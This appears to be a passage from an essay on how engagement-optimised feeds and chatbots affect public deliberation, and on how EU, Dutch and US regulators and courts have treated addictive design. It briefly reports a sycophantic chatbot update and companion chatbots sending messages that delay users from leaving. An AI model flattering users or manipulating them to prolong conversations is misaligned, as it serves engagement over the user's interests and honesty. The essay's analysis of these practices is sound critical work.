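A chatbot could improve on a feed here, because the user asks for what she wants to know and can ask what a word means. It needn't show her the angriest version of a story first. Accuracy was a serious problem in 2025, when the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters check four assistants' answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, most often with sources. Models have improved a great deal since, so the rate today is probably lower.

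Even a perfectly accurate chatbot would change how people come across news. Users have to think of a question first, so they miss headlines they would have seen by chance in a feed. A resident who has never heard of her town's flood wall won't ask a chatbot about it. A service that began each day with a short list of local decisions could solve this problem, if people wanted it.

### A conversation nobody else can see

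Two residents who watched the same clip of a council meeting can argue about it. If one says it leaves out the chairman's apology, the other can watch it again to check. Even in a heavily personalised feed, a post usually has an author, a link and a place for replies. But when a resident asks a chatbot about the council's plan, only she sees its summary. A shopkeeper who also asks gets a different summary, and neither of them knows how the two differ.

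This affects each of the three requirements of deliberation differently. The resident may give the plan as much attention as before, and understand it better. But attention overlaps less in the sense that matters for a public, because people no longer know what others have read. Mistakes also become harder to correct. If the local paper prints the wrong date for the vote, a reader writes in and everyone sees the correction. A chatbot's mistake appears in only one conversation, so the resident may not find out until they arrive at an empty council chamber.

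Questions asked in public also used to leave a record for others. If she had asked on the town's online forum what would happen to deliveries, the next person could have found the answer there. Denton and colleagues describe a worry among researchers that people who get answers on demand will contribute less to this shared knowledge.

They also argue that private comfort may weaken public action. Shared grief or outrage after a crisis has often helped people to recognise a common problem and press for something to be done. If each person takes these feelings to a chatbot, that pressure may never build up. The 300 shopkeepers who each worry privately about the bollards could all have sympathetic conversations with a chatbot on the same night and feel better in the morning, without learning that the others were worried too. Chatbots would then be a new cause of the problem Dewey described,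 in which a public can't recognise itself.

Denton and colleagues offer this as a possibility, but there are reasons to doubt it is common. People have always discussed politics privately with their families, and have often taken what they worked out there to a meeting. A chatbot can help a nervous resident write her first letter to the council, and could also tell her when a residents' group meets. Experiments could test whether private conversations replace public ones or prepare people for them, but they would have to follow what people do after the chat ends.

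### AI as a mediator

The privacy of a chatbot conversation is a design choice. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues had a language model write for a group instead. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The model drafted several statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system then combined the predicted rankings, much as in an election, to choose a statement. Members criticised it, and the model revised it in response.

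Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided after the process. The revised statements also gave some weight to the minority's objections, so they didn't only reflect what the majority already thought.

Each group thus had one text to criticise together, though the same technology can also give 1,000 people 1,000 private summaries. Like an engagement-optimised system, the system selected text by predicted approval, but it needed the approval of everyone in the group, and members stated that approval after reading. This resembles the bridging approach to ranking, except that the model can write a statement both sides accept when nobody has posted one.

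The experiment has limits that matter when applying its results to a larger public. The human mediators were participants in the study, not professionals. Group members read the AI's statement of the group's views and did not talk to one another, so they had no practice in listening to an annoyed opponent. Most importantly, the researchers had recruited them and given them a question and a time, which supplied the attention that engagement-optimised systems may take away. A mediator can improve a discussion once people have turned up, but it can't make the public care about the issue.

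### Assistants that save time, and the arrival of advertising

People use many chatbots to finish a task rather than for companionship, and a good assistant finishes it quickly. A resident who would never read a 60-page consultation document might read a one-page summary and ask two questions about it. Such an assistant is much closer than a feed to the filters that Herbert Simon wanted.

People may not spend the time an assistant saves them on public affairs, as the Facebook experiments showed. But a shorter task takes less attention whatever they do next, and the attention needed may be stopping busy people from following public questions. In the earlier example of the bad contract, a household had to give up an evening worth £20 to follow it. If an assistant cut this to ten minutes worth £1, following the contract would be worthwhile for the first 50 households, which could each expect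 to gain £4.

How a company earns its money affects whether it wants a user's task to end. Suppose each message costs 0.2p in computing. A subscriber who pays a flat fee and sends an extra 100 messages costs the company 20p, so it has some reason to answer her well the first time. It also has to keep her subscription, but it gains nothing from a long conversation in itself. If she instead uses a free version whose advertisements bring in an average of 0.5p per message, the same 100 messages earn the company 30p after costs. These prices are invented, but they show how advertising can turn extra messages from a loss into a profit.

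OpenAI has begun to sell advertising. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the company would put advertisements in ChatGPT but keep its business version free of them. By the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, from tens of thousands of advertisers. That is a fast start, but only about 0.4 percent of Meta's annual rate of advertising revenue that summer. OpenAI also sells subscriptions and charges other companies to use its models, so it depends on advertising much less than Meta does.

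OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that advertisements do not change the chatbot's answers. The trade site PPC Land also quotes the company as saying that it "does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", but doubts whether it will keep that promise under pressure to meet revenue targets. Free users can turn advertisements off but then get fewer free messages a day, which shows that the company sees advertising as something users accept in exchange for use.

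Advertising may reward long sessions less in an assistant than in a feed. A person who asks which dishwasher to buy is immediately valuable to an advertiser, and an extra hour of chat about her weekend may add little. A company selling such advertising would want more questions about shopping, but might still answer each one quickly. Companion apps have less reason to be brief, because the conversation is the product. Some of the apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested also carry advertisements.

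OpenAI's promise about time spent is also narrower than it sounds. In its account of the sycophantic update, the company said its A/B tests looked at users' ratings, their preferences between replies and their "usage patterns". As with feeds, a company that releases whichever version people use more is favouring use, even if time spent isn't a training goal. OpenAI, like X, hasn't published the test results it used to choose between versions.

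## Which harm regulators and courts have recognised

Since 2022, European and American authorities have begun to treat some engagement-optimised designs as a legal wrong. Each law, ruling or settlement identifies the harmed party as an individual user, children as a group, or the public, and that choice affects the remedy. For example, limiting a 14-year-old to an hour of Instagram a day may help her sleep, but it will not increase the number of voters in her town who follow what the council does.

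### Europe's duty to assess risks

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 comes closest to recognising a harm to the public. It puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The preamble justifies these duties partly by the platforms' role in public debate. It also says that companies generally design their services to suit business models that often depend on advertising.

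Article 34 requires these companies to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks from their algorithms, at least once a year (FRA, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022). The listed risks include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes" (Prighter, *Article 34*). The next item covers public health, minors and serious harm to a person's physical and mental wellbeing. Article 35 requires companies to reduce the risks they find.

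On paper, the Act gives harm to civic discourse and harm to wellbeing equal standing, but its preamble covers civic discourse in a single sentence with no examples. The preamble's paragraph on wellbeing mentions interface designs that may stimulate "behavioural addictions". The Act also makes companies that break it liable for the damage users suffer as a result, but has no equivalent for damage to public debate.

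Companies write the risk assessments themselves. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the advocacy groups Liberties and EPD, reviews the assessments that seven large services published in November 2025. Most of the companies blamed threats to civic discourse on bad actors, such as foreign propagandists, and treated the threats as a problem for election periods. The companies seldom examined engagement ranking as a cause, and they left out the baseline figures an outsider would need to tell whether a remedy had worked. The two groups want stricter enforcement, which could bias their review, but anyone can check whether an assessment contains baseline figures.

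The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, issued *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) on election risks. In December 2024 it opened an investigation into TikTok after Romania annulled the first round of its presidential election. But DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* finds the Act's record sobering in that election and in later ones in Germany and Poland.

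### Addictive design at TikTok and Meta

The European Commission's two preliminary findings on addictive design concern wellbeing. In February 2026, the Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It said TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users, including minors and vulnerable adults, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. In July, the Commission made much the same case against Meta (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

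In both cases the Commission thought the existing time-management tools were too easy to dismiss. It suggested that Meta switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. For Meta, the maximum would be about $12 billion, based on 2025 revenue.

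Neither announcement mentions civic discourse, although Article 34 requires companies to assess the same recommender systems for risks to it. A less engagement-oriented feed might also help public debate, but the Commission would judge it by whether people scrolled less compulsively. The two goals can conflict. Americans whom researchers paid to leave Facebook in 2018 freed up an hour a day but followed the news less.

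The legal basis is also in doubt. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that a public authority may punish a company only under a rule that made clear what the company had to do. The Act doesn't define addictive design or mention infinite scroll, and the Commission has issued no guidelines on addiction comparable to those on elections. The essay predicts that courts will rule against the Commission on this point. It describes the findings as an opening offer in a negotiation, since a final decision may not come until 2027 or later and appeals could add years.

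This objection is stronger against the remedies than against the charge. A company that had read the preamble should have expected addictive interfaces to count as a risk to assess, but it could reasonably have failed to foresee that autoplay had to be off by default. *Press-Release Governance* also criticises the focus on compulsive scrolling for presenting an individual, psychological harm and leaving out others, including the distortion of political processes.

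### A Dutch case about feeds and an election

One European case did connect feed design to an election. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta in September 2025, shortly before the parliamentary election of 29 October. Article 38 of the Act, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Facebook and Instagram had such an option, but both apps returned to the profiled feed whenever a user closed them or moved to another section.

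The Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta on 2 October. Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*, explains that the court treated resetting users' choice as a "dark pattern", a design that undermines free choice, because people would tire of choosing again every time. The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice last and the option easier to find, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million.

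Meta said the ordered changes would take months. The day before the election, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended the order until 31 December, accepting that a faster, temporary fix would be riskier (*ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2025:2886*, 2025). Meta says it made the changes on 6 January, about ten weeks after the vote, even though the election had helped make the case urgent.

In March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders on the main appeal (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026) and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, less than an hour of Meta's worldwide revenue. Meta had by then dropped its challenge to the finding that it had broken the Act, though it plans to contest that finding in separate proceedings. Fabbri (2026) reports in *Ineffective by design* that Meta has also taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

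The ruling protects users' freedom to gather information, which the appeal judges described as part of freedom of expression. Public debate is a reason for taking that right seriously. A summary from Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site, reports that the first judge stressed the right's importance for protecting public debate. Bits of Freedom (2025) went further, arguing that people can't participate fully in public debate unless they decide what appears in their feeds.

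The court did not have to decide whether profiled feeds damage debate, and the remedy doesn't guarantee improvement. Fabbri asks whether people will use the control it gives them. Those who do may see more material from untrustworthy sources, as participants in the 2020 chronological-feed experiment on Facebook did.

### American verdicts and settlements

In the United States, the main cases concern children and teenagers. On 25 March 2026, a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive features, as Verfassungsblog's *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (2026) reports. The plaintiff, a young woman, said she had become addicted to the apps as a child.

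American plaintiffs have a particular reason to base their claims on a platform's design, because Section 230, a federal law of 1996, largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Under that law, a claim that a video harmed a girl will probably fail, but a claim that autoplay kept her watching until three in the morning has a chance. The law also makes it hard to sue over a feed that shows a town's residents many misleading posts about their council.

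State governments brought the largest case. In August, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Meta had agreed to settle the claims of 47 states, about a week into a trial in Oakland, California. *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026) takes its slightly lower figure from court records. Either sum is about 8 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue.

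The states accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children and of hiding this from the public. They also accused it of collecting data on children under 13 without parental consent, which is a complaint about data extraction. The two claims required different evidence, and either could have succeeded without the other.

Under the settlement, Meta will put a hard cap on children's daily time on Instagram and Facebook, add pauses, and stop sending them push notifications during school hours. It will also check ages more reliably, strengthen parental controls and limit features such as "like" counts. Virginia's attorney general said Meta had deceived the public, meaning that it had misled families about a product's safety. Consumer protection law lets a state act on behalf of millions of people without claiming that they can no longer deliberate together.

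In October, Meta also settled mid-trial with a teenager who blamed Instagram and Facebook for damage to her mental health, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). It settled another case, in which two plaintiffs had accused Meta and Snap of fostering addictive behaviour, according to CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial*. These settlements bring money and, in the states' case, new designs, but they give higher courts fewer chances to decide whether an engagement-optimised feed is a defective product.

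### The dispute over addiction

The companies reject the science as well as the legal claims. TikTok called the Commission's findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told the jury in the first trial that heavy use could be a problem without being a clinical addiction. The standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses supports this distinction, as it lists gambling disorder but no disorder of social media use. A teenager may also turn to her phone because she is already depressed.

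The Commission replies that research shows these designs may lead to compulsive behaviour and weaken self-control. It also drew on the companies' internal data and on interviews with specialists in behavioural addiction. The lack of a diagnosis doesn't rule out addiction, because psychiatrists classed problem gambling as an addiction only in 2013, long after people began losing their wages to slot machines. The experiment with time limits supports a more modest claim than either side's, that many people use these apps more than they would choose to, whether or not they are ill.

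How much the dispute matters depends on the type of case. The Commission has to show that a company failed to assess or reduce a foreseeable risk across its users, which it can do without diagnosing anyone. A plaintiff seeking damages for depression has to show that the app contributed to her own depression, and the company's lawyers can point to her family, school and earlier health as other possible causes. Proof of addiction would help her but would not be enough by itself.

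### Free speech and California's feed law

California's SB 976 bars platforms from giving minors a feed personalised from their past behaviour unless a parent consents. It also limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day and, by 2027, requires companies to assess whether a user is a minor. Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to block key parts of the law, arguing that they violate free speech. Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*).

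The companies' argument starts from the established principle that a newspaper editor exercises free speech in choosing which letters to print, although other people wrote them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court applied this principle to platforms' decisions about moderating content. The companies can argue that deciding what to put first is also speech, even when they do it to increase engagement, just as an editor who leads with football to sell papers is still exercising free speech.

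Davila accepted that moderation can be speech, because a company that bans posts promoting self-harm is making a moral judgement. But he held that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A platform shows someone cat videos because a model predicts that she will watch them, and the selection need not reflect the opinion of anyone at the company. The Supreme Court had left room for this view in *Moody* by declining to decide the status of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

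The comparison to a mirror is imperfect, because X's engineers shape what people see. They decided that a reply should count for ten times as much as a like, and they lower the scores of posts from strangers. But these are choices about which behaviour to encourage, and the company could make them without reading any posts. The ruling was also preliminary. Davila decided only that the companies were unlikely to win, and a later court may disagree.

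If his reasoning survives, it will protect laws about children's compulsive use much better than laws about public debate. A rule that turns off personalisation or limits a session to an hour applies equally to all content, but a rule that makes feeds carry more local news, or fewer attacks on opponents, requires the government to prefer some content. American courts are very suspicious of such rules.

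The reasoning could also make a company's feed harder to regulate if the company began to favour posts for their fairness or public importance, because Davila considered that kind of judgement expressive. A company that ranks purely by predicted watch time has only a weak claim to be speaking.

Settlements partly avoid these limits, because a company can agree to restrictions that a legislature may be unable to impose. In 2025 a federal appeals court blocked a separate part of SB 976 that would have hidden "like" counts from minors by default, because it restricted speech. Meta then agreed to limit such counts in its settlement with the states. A company is unlikely to accept such terms, however, unless it fears losing a trial.

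### Rules for companion chatbots

Laws on companion chatbots also focus on the individual user. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companions to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. Companies must also have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has a similar rule on suicide. For users the company knows are minors, it also requires a reminder every three hours to take a break, and measures to prevent sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

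These rules would cover little of the behaviour researchers have measured. In the experiment on goodbyes, a message that delayed people from leaving kept them for an average of 98 seconds, and a companion could send one every evening without triggering the three-hour reminder. An early draft of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and against encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. The final law therefore addresses some of the worst harms that can occur in long conversations but does not directly forbid companies from training companions to prolong conversations.

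Neither law addresses how private conversations affect the public's shared knowledge. A chatbot could give 900 residents the same incomplete account of their high street without breaking either law.

### Why the law follows identifiable victims

So far, regulators and courts have imposed penalties, damages and redesigns mostly for harm to users, especially young ones. They have treated harm to public debate mainly as a risk for companies to assess. The Dutch case is a partial exception, because concern for elections strengthened a claim about users' rights. This focus on users may partly reflect stronger evidence of harm to individuals than to the public.

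Rules of proof would still favour individual claims even if the evidence improved. In the town with the bad contract, each household that pays attention to the contract adds 2 percentage points to the chance of stopping it. Suppose 35 households would have paid attention, but an app captures the attention of five of them. The chance of stopping the contract falls from 70 to 60 percent.

Suppose the contract goes ahead and a household sues the app's owner for the £200 it has lost. Out of 100 such towns, the contract would go ahead in 40 with the app and in 30 without it. The chance that the app caused the contract to go ahead in this town is therefore 10 in 40, or 25 percent. Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the loss, so this household would lose its case, as would any other household in any such town. The company would pay nothing, even though the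 app caused the contract to go ahead in 10 of the 100 towns. A duty to assess foreseeable risks avoids this problem because nobody has to prove what would have happened in a particular town.

Standing, the right to bring a case, is a further obstacle. In American federal courts, a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury of her own, and a complaint about public life that she shares with every other citizen is not usually enough. A teenager with an eating disorder clearly has standing, but a voter whose neighbours have stopped reading about the council probably doesn't. Dutch law allows a foundation such as Bits of Freedom to bring a collective claim for users, which helps to explain why a case about feeds and elections reached judgment in Amsterdam.

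In California the companies used free speech as a defence against regulation, whereas in Amsterdam it supported the order, because the judges were protecting users' freedom to find information. But the preamble to the European Act also calls for companies to give particular consideration to freedom of expression when they choose how to reduce a risk.

This caution is reasonable because a government that could order feeds to improve public debate would have to decide what counts as an improvement, and much of that debate is about the government. An official might conclude, perhaps correctly, that criticism of a minister was crowding out calmer subjects. Giving users a lasting choice of feed, as the Dutch court did, means officials don't have to decide what improves debate, but it helps only if enough people choose a different feed and that feed serves debate better.
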